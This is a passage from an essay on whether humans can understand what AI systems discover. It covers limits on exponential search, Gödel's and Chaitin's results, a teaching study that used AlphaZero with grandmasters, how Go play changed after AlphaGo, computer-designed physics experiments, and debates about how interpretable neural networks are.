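Suppose that a machine can solve problems of size $n$ by a method that takes $2^n$ steps. Another machine, $s$ times faster, can in the same time solve problems of size

$$n' = n + \log_2 s.$$

A machine a million times faster can therefore add only about 20 to the size of the problem. Even Aaronson's factor of $10^{20}$ adds only 66. More time or more people would also help little. Eight billion people who divided the work perfectly would add 33.

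Aaronson writes that the gaps in complexity theory are so vast that "one has to consider them qualitative gaps as well". His example is the difference between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book. This is a serious problem for the bound argument, which relies on a distinction between speed and capacity. Suppose two mathematicians are looking for a 30-step proof. One can usually narrow the next step down to two possibilities, while the other sees ten that look equally good. At one attempt per second, the first would need at most 34 years to try every combination, and the second about $3\times10^{22}$ years. Although the second could in principle find anything the first could, this would never make a practical difference.

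However, the exponential gap applies to finding the proof, not to following it once somebody has written it down. In a 1956 letter that Aaronson discusses, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how hard it is to discover whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. Trying every string of 1,000 binary symbols would take $2^{1000}$ attempts, far more than any computer could finish. But anyone who has the proof can check it line by line in a time that grows only modestly with its length. Gödel wondered whether there might be a quick way to find proofs too, which is essentially the P versus NP problem. Aaronson says that if there were, it would be as though anyone who could appreciate a great symphony could compose one. The problem is still open, though nearly all experts think that no such method exists.

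Exponential growth therefore means that people could not, in practice, have discovered every result for themselves. They may still be able to understand a result when a machine explains it, because the machine has already done the searching. That depends on whether a short enough explanation exists and whether the machine can find it. If the machine can't find one, people may face another enormous search for an explanation of a result they already know is true.

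These limits apply to machines too. Speed alone can't overcome an exponential problem, so the impressive results of 2026 must come largely from better judgement about where to look. Patel raised a more basic limit when he asked Deutsch whether a finite supply of matter would restrict how much anyone could ever compute. Deutsch answered that theories of the universe change too often to settle the question, and that such a limit would differ from one built into human hardware. He is right that it would give machines no permanent advantage over people. But it would mean that some things people could understand "given enough time" would take more time than there is.

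### Short statements with enormous proofs

Gödel's work shows that, for any fixed set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some provable truths have no proof of reasonable length. No formula that a computer can evaluate takes the length of a theorem and gives an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. If such a formula existed, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this.

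In the same year, Gödel published a short paper on how much a stronger system of axioms can shorten proofs. For an example in the spirit of his result, let $S$ be a system of axioms, and let $G$ be the statement that $G$ itself has no proof in $S$ shorter than $10^{100}$ symbols.

1. Suppose that $G$ did have a proof that short. Then $G$ would be false, and $S$ would have proved something false.
2. So if $S$ proves only true statements, $G$ has no such proof, which is exactly what $G$ states. $G$ is therefore true.
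3. $S$ can also prove $G$, by going through every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof of $G$.
4. But since $G$ is true, every proof of it in $S$ must have at least $10^{100}$ symbols, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Steps 1 and 2 prove $G$ in a few lines and about a minute because they use an idea that $S$ does not contain, namely that $S$ can be trusted. Someone who had to prove $G$ within $S$ would need more paper than the universe could supply.

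No amount of time or paper could have made up for the missing idea. People do have that idea, so the example is no evidence that anything is beyond them, but it shows what a real difference in capacity might look like. Colin McGinn thinks that whatever explains consciousness may be a principle people cannot form. A machine that had such a principle might have short, clear proofs of statements that people could prove only with proofs too long to write out. People could not rely on the machine's proofs without knowing that the principle was true, and they might have no way to find out.

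A machine would also have such limits, because some short statements would have only enormous proofs under its own axioms and rules. It could add new principles, but so can people. No computer program can list a set of principles that settles every question of arithmetic without proving anything false. Gödel's results therefore apply to machines as much as to people, and they count against the view that a mind with fixed ideas could work out everything given enough time.

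Gregory Chaitin's work, which began in the 1960s, concerns facts that nobody can shorten. He measured the complexity of a string of symbols by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, but most strings have none much shorter than themselves, because there are too few short programs for every string to have one. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of $n$ binary digits have a program more than ten digits shorter than the string.

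Chaitin also defined a number, $\Omega$, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. Its digits have definite values, but a system whose axioms take up $N$ bits can determine at most about $N$ of its binary digits, plus a fixed number that does not depend on the axioms. To prove more, a mathematician would have to add about one bit of information to the axioms for each extra digit.

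A machine with a better memory could store more such digits than people could. But it would not understand them any better, because there is no shorter explanation of why they are as they are. Deutsch made a similar point when he told Patel that undecidable facts need not stop people from understanding physics. If the laws of nature contained a function that nobody could evaluate, he said, physicists could name it and study its properties. They could not make some predictions, but they could still understand what the function was and how it entered into the laws.

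### Catching up with each result but never with all of them

Even if people are capable of understanding each discovery machines make, they could still fall further and further behind. Suppose machines produce 100 results a year and people come to understand 10 a year, starting with the oldest. After 50 years, machines have produced 5,000 results and people understand 500. Machines had produced those 500 by the end of year 5, so people are 45 years behind.

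In this example, nothing stays out of reach for good. People understand the 1,000th result after a century and the 10,000th after a thousand years. But at the end of year $t$, the number still waiting is

$$100t - 10t = 90t,$$

and it never stops growing. If machines stopped work after 50 years, people would need another 450 to catch up.

The bound argument can slide from one of these facts to the other. Let $U(r,t)$ mean that people understand result $r$ by year $t$, and let $M_t$ be the set of results that machines have produced by then. In the example, people eventually understand each result:

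$$\forall r\,\exists t\; U(r,t).$$

But there is never a year in which they understand everything that machines have found:

$$\neg\exists t>0\;\forall r\in M_t\; U(r,t).$$

The machines are ahead "only in time", which matches the argument's conclusion, but from the first year onwards they always have results that no living person understands. Someone born in year 50 would die before people understood that year's discoveries. If machine output doubled every year instead, then after 50 years people would have reached only what the machines produced about halfway through year 3.

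There are signs that a backlog has begun to form. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) noted in September that researchers had started using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form that others can follow. *Even more on AI and math* mentions that the researcher Dominik Peters has a collection of AI-generated proofs that he hasn't had time to write up properly. It also raises the concern that people may not have enough capacity to understand all such proofs deeply or to find clearer versions. These early reports cover a few subjects and don't establish how fast the backlog is growing.

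More people might help, but perhaps not in proportion to their number. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* estimated that the number of important advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and argued that the scientific community can't absorb most of what it produces. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. The estimate is weak evidence for either explanation because it relied on lists of significant advances, which tend to be limited in length however much science there is. Still, hiring more researchers doesn't increase the number of papers each one can read in a year.

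The example also assumes that people learn the results one at a time and in order. They could instead start with the most important, and one good theory might explain hundreds of results. Newton's laws, for example, let students understand the motions of planets and moons without studying each separately. If people could keep finding theories like that, ten ideas a year might cover a hundred results, or a thousand. But if machine results became more varied or relied more heavily on one another, each might require years of preparation, and the gap would widen. The outcome depends on how quickly people can find or learn general ideas, and the number of theorems is a poor measure of that.

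### Whether an enhanced person still counts

Deutsch's answer to all these difficulties is that people can improve their own hardware. Vinge also took this idea seriously and called it intelligence amplification. In 1993 he thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He also discussed connecting computers directly to the nervous system, perhaps through the optic nerve at about a million bits per second. At that rate, the compact version of the Riemann proof would arrive in about half a minute, assuming 50 characters a line. But the recipient would still have to understand it, and a faster connection would not help them keep more than four things in mind.

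Suppose an implant enlarged someone's working memory from four items to forty, and they then came up with an idea nobody had ever had. It seems natural to call the idea their own, as we would if they had used a pencil. If the implant instead contained an AI that worked out the idea and placed the finished sentence in their mind, the AI would be the originator, and the person would be more like the one in Searle's Chinese room. Real devices could fall anywhere between these cases, so it may not always be clear who had the idea.

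Vinge argued that a mind whose capacity stayed the same would, after a few thousand years, look more like "a repeating tape loop than a person". To make use of endless time, it would have to grow, and it might end up with little in common with the person it had once been. Humanity partly avoids this problem because each generation can start afresh with what the last one wrote down, but this only helps with ideas that a new human mind can take in.

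Applying a looser standard to people than to animals would also be unfair. If Deutsch is right, somebody could rewire an ape so that it understood quantum computing. We would say that the rewiring had turned the ape into something that could understand it, not that apes can understand it given enough time. If people needed an equally drastic change to understand what a machine had learned, the machine would have understood something that people, as they are now, could not.

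One way to tell whether an enhancement merely saves time is for an enhanced person who understands a new idea to try teaching it to unenhanced people. If they succeeded, the idea was within human capacity, and the enhancement had only made it quicker to find. If they kept failing, even though they remembered what it was like not to understand the idea, that would be better evidence of a human limit than any machine could provide.

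## Whether people can be taught what machines have learned

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn a machine's ideas by trying to teach some to four of the world's best chess players. They extracted concepts from Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero and turned them into puzzles. All four players did better on new puzzles after studying the program's solutions.

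The experiment tests whether people can grasp a machine's ideas. It does not test the origin premise, because AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. The test is harder than the bound argument requires, because AlphaZero took only the rules from people. But McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already found many human chess concepts in the program's network, so a machine can evidently arrive at our ideas without learning them from us.

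### How the researchers found something to teach

Inside AlphaZero, a chess position becomes a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, so that a position can have more or less of it, as a town can be further north or south. To find new concepts, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines it had considered. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's numbers at step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ its numbers at the same step of a worse one. They looked for the direction $v$ that solves

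$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v\cdot z_t^{+}\ \ge\ v\cdot z_t^{-}\ \text{ for every } t.$$

The condition means that the preferred line has at least as much of the concept as the alternative at every step. For plans that avoid something, Schut and colleagues reversed the inequality. $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the numbers in $v$, and keeping it small makes most of them zero, which keeps the concept simple. They searched only positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This favoured ideas that the program had learned late.

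The search produced many concepts that were already familiar to people or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether they could reconstruct it more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. The first filter removed 97.6 percent of the concepts and the second removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 18 in every 1,000.

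### What the grandmasters learned

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). Each worked on three or four concepts without being told what they were. The players first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move.

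| Player | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25 percent to 47 percent. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. The standard error measures how much chance could have shifted the average, and this one looks too small. Puzzle scores are whole numbers, and since eight rose, three stayed the same and two fell, the usual formula can't give a standard error below about 0.32. The gain is therefore at most 2.7 times its standard error, not the seven times the published figure implies. That is still fair evidence that the players improved.

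The result is weaker evidence that the grandmasters improved because they had learned these particular concepts. The study had no control group of players who spent the same time on AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions. The researchers made that comparison only for the AI student, which learned much more from positions that illustrated the concept than from random ones. The grandmasters might only have learned to expect odd-looking moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, though they think players this strong already look for such moves.

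In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, where it provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so several moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better off. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of four afterwards.

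The grandmaster could also explain part of the idea, writing that the bishop move "is clever as it provokes" the pawn advance h6. The published comment also describes how White could target that pawn, but it does not mention the queen sacrifice, which the researchers thought was the new part. Schut and colleagues could not fully say what united the puzzles either. They note that any description in words will make a new concept sound like old ones. The study therefore shows that experts could use some of AlphaZero's ideas in new positions, but it provides much less evidence about whether they understood why those ideas work.

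The scores could also understate what the players understood, because a player might understand a plan and sensibly decline to try it. Schut and colleagues observed that the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in the final round and then chose another. AlphaZero can calculate through complicated positions, while people tire and run short of time, so they often prefer a safer move.

The researchers kept only concepts that a student network could learn from examples, so they would have discarded any that no student could learn. They would also have missed any idea that did not correspond to a single direction. Because the student was a network, a concept could have passed the filter and still been beyond people. The two concepts on which scores fell could be examples, but four puzzles before and four after are far too few to tell. One of the grandmasters may just have needed more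 practice with AlphaZero's tendency to choose space over extra pieces.

### What happened to professional Go

Professional Go players have been learning from machines for much longer, though not as part of a planned experiment. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, with moves that astonished the commentators. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues published a study of more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a modern Go program to compare the player's chance of winning after that move with the chance after the program's preferred move. A smaller gap meant a better decision.

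The quality of human play in Go had changed little for decades, but it rose markedly after AlphaGo. Players also more often made moves that nobody had played before in the same situation, and these new moves became associated with better decisions. Shin and colleagues, who used a program to judge the quality of play, found that even moves that differed from the program's choice had improved. Players could have raised their scores by memorising the program's preferred openings, but that would not explain the improvement in these other moves.

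Go teachers used to warn students against invading a corner early, because the opponent gets a strong wall facing the centre in return. But AI programs invaded early, and professionals now do the same. They can also explain that the wall is often worth less than people had thought. People could have had this idea without a machine, but they had played Go for well over two thousand years without taking it seriously.

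An earlier study by Shin and others suggests that watching AlphaGo's games helped players little, if at all, and that they improved more once free programs let them try their own moves and see how the machine would reply. Sukwoong Choi and colleagues later found that younger players gained the most. None of these studies had a control group, since every professional lived through the same events, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if players had improved so much just then for some other reason.

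In 2023 the American amateur Kellin Pelrine beat a leading superhuman Go program in 14 games out of 15. Another AI system had found that the program often failed to detect when an opponent was slowly surrounding a large group of its stones. Pelrine studied the method and then used it without a computer's help. Professionals still lose to the best programs in ordinary games, however, and nobody has worked out how much of the remaining gap comes from faster calculation and how much from ideas people have yet to learn.

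### Experiments that physicists did not design

Physicists usually want to know why a design works, while a Go player can be content with a move that wins. In 2014 Mario Krenn, a physicist then in Vienna, was trying to link three photons through an unusual kind of quantum entanglement. His group could not see how to do it, so Krenn wrote a program called Melvin that tried combinations of standard laboratory parts and found a design that worked.

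Another of Melvin's designs made no sense to Krenn's group at first. They eventually saw that it overlapped the paths of photons from different crystals so precisely that nobody could tell which crystal a photon came from. Physicists had used a simpler version of this trick in the early 1990s. The group could then extend the idea to other cases, which is good evidence that they had understood it and not just copied the design.

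Krenn and his colleagues then found a way to draw such experiments. Each photon path is a dot, and each crystal that can send a pair of photons down two paths is a line between two dots. To get one photon in every path, the experimenter needs a set of lines that touches each dot exactly once. Suppose the aim is for four photons always to agree on one of several values, with a separate pairing of the dots for each value. Four dots can pair off in only three ways:

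$$\{12,34\},\quad \{13,24\},\quad \{14,23\}.$$

A setup of this kind can therefore provide three values but not four, unless some of the unwanted outcomes cancel. A physicist can see this from the drawing without calculating a quantum state. A later program, Theseus, searched among the drawings and removed every line it could, which made its designs much easier to understand. Melvin's results had been hard to follow partly because of how the program presented them.

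Other designs have taken longer to explain. In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari described computer-designed detectors for gravitational waves, the ripples in space that colliding black holes produce. In simulations, the best designs could survey up to 50 times as much of the universe as the leading human design. One had an extra ring, kilometres long, in which light circulated before reaching the sensor. The physicists took months to work out that the ring reduced quantum noise using principles that Russian theorists had identified decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice. The researchers published 50 of the designs, many of which were still unexplained.

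The designs people have explained are probably closest to physics they already knew, so those designs are a poor guide to the rest. But the unexplained designs are weak evidence of a limit to human understanding, because very few people have the expertise to study them and some of those people have spent only months doing so.

Krenn, now at the University of Tübingen, warns that computers will probably soon produce solutions that physicists can no longer understand, which he calls the "dystopia of future science" (Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns*, 2026). He also hopes that new tools, perhaps themselves based on AI, could break such solutions into manageable pieces. In 2024 he and others trained a language model to write short programs that each generate designs for a family of experiments. A physicist who reads such a program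 can see what the designs have in common, which is hard to see from any one design.

In 2022 Krenn and colleagues suggested that an AI system understands a theory if it can teach the theory to a human expert about as well as a human teacher could. Passing this test would be excellent evidence of understanding. But if failing it counted as proof that the machine did not understand, the bound argument would be true by definition, because no machine could count as understanding something it could not teach us.

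### Reading the ideas inside language models

Researchers have to find a language model's concepts before anyone can teach them to people. They long believed that this would be difficult because many of a network's units, or neurons, seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous example, a neuron in an early image-recognition model, responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons, so researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study them.

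Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI startup Goodfire, had helped to find those early examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that he and others had misread them. The neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape common to both, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata thinks that a neuron usually comes to detect new things by extending what it already detects. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

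A neuron's activity can go above or below zero, and Cammarata counts the two directions separately. In a preliminary check of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90 percent of these directions had one main job and about 7 percent had two related jobs. He and his colleagues did not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found fewer than 2 percent of the neurons in an older model interpretable. He calls his new view a working hypothesis and says the exact figures depend on what counts as one job.

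Neel Nanda, who works on the same problems at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture, Newsroom America reports. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). Nanda's team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks as its main goal. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings.

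The figures of 90 percent and 0.01 percent could both be right, because they measure different things. Someone with a good dictionary could look up 90 percent of the words in a physics paper and still not follow the argument. Cammarata accepts that it is unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. In November his colleagues published further evidence in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which found that neurons are "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable", where sparse means that only a few matter at any one moment.

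A reply by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, shows why this may not make large models easy to follow. It measured how many neurons a model needs for each word or piece of a word to predict almost as well as it does with all of them. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. A person who could name each of those neurons would still have to understand how they work together.

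If Cammarata is right, alien concepts are at least uncommon among single neurons, which favors the reach premise more than most researchers would have expected a few years ago. But a short label can predict when a neuron is active without capturing everything the model uses it for. The unexplained neurons may reflect noise, familiar ideas that the researchers' tools missed, or something new.

Pierucci and colleagues call the last kind "xeno-representations" in their September 2026 paper, *Xeno-Interpretability*. They leave open whether trained models have any, but describe a method that could help to look for them. One system translates a pattern of activity into ordinary words, and a second tries to rebuild the pattern from the words alone. If the rebuilt pattern differs from the original, the translation has lost something.

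The missing part might be a concept people lack, or it might be missing because the translator did a poor job or the description was too short. People might also be able to learn the concept even though they have no word for it yet. Testing that would require trying to teach it to them, and if the lessons failed, somebody would have to work out why.

### What a failed lesson would show

People might fail to learn a machine's idea because the explanation was bad, because they had too little time, or because the idea was really beyond them. Hal Finney's test of giving people unlimited time would separate the last two, but a short study can easily confuse them. Suppose a student's score after $t$ weeks of lessons is

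$$s(t)=c-(c-b)\,e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $b$ is the score at the start, $c$ is the highest score the student could ever approach, and $\tau$ sets how slowly they learn. Suppose two students both start at 25 percent. One could eventually approach 95 percent but learns slowly, with $\tau=70$. The other learns faster, with $\tau=20$, but can never pass 45 percent. After four weeks both score about 29 percent. After two years the first scores 79 percent and the second is still at 45 percent. The grandmasters had a fixed amount of time with AlphaZero's concepts, so nobody knows which of these students they resembled.

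In 2018 Stephen Muggleton and colleagues found that people could apply a rule that a machine had learned even when they had failed to work out the rule from examples. The chess study lacked this kind of comparison. Some of the same researchers later taught people a simple game and found that a machine's explanation could make them play worse, particularly if its rule took too much effort to follow. A single failed lesson is therefore weak evidence that people can't learn what a machine has learned, because the lesson itself may have been bad.

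A fuller version of the earlier thought experiment, in which AI systems could teach an idea to one another but not to people, would help to separate these causes:

1. Collect machine concepts that help with problems whose answers people can check, and confirm that separately built AI students can learn each one and use it on new problems.
2. Divide human experts at random into groups. Some study the concepts, while others spend the same time on unrelated solutions from the same machine.
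3. Give the groups that study the concepts different kinds of lesson, such as worked examples, written explanations and a tutor that answers questions. Let AI systems keep revising the lessons to improve the students' scores.
4. Test everyone on new problems every month for several years, and ask them to explain their answers to experts who have not seen the lessons.

Each cause of failure should leave a different pattern in the results.

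| Result | Most likely reason |
|---|---|
| The AI students fail too | The machine's success did not depend on an idea it could pass on |
| People fail with one kind of lesson and succeed with another | Bad explanation |
| People's scores are low but still rising | Too little time |
| People's scores stop rising with every kind of lesson, while the AI students master the concept | Possibly a real limit |

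The last result would be much more convincing if researchers had predicted it. For example, people struggle to consider more than about four interacting factors at once, so researchers could build two sets of artificial concepts that take equally long to state. Students could learn the factors separately in one set, but would have to consider ten together in the other. Researchers could also limit some of the AI students to four factors at once. If people and the restricted AI students stopped improving on the same concepts, while unrestricted AI students learned them all, the number of factors would be a good explanation of the failure.

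Even then, somebody might later find a definition that reduced the ten factors to two. The researchers could offer a large prize for a lesson that worked and leave it open for decades. If serious attempts by people and machines kept failing, the case that the concept was alien would grow stronger each year, though a single successful lesson would refute it.
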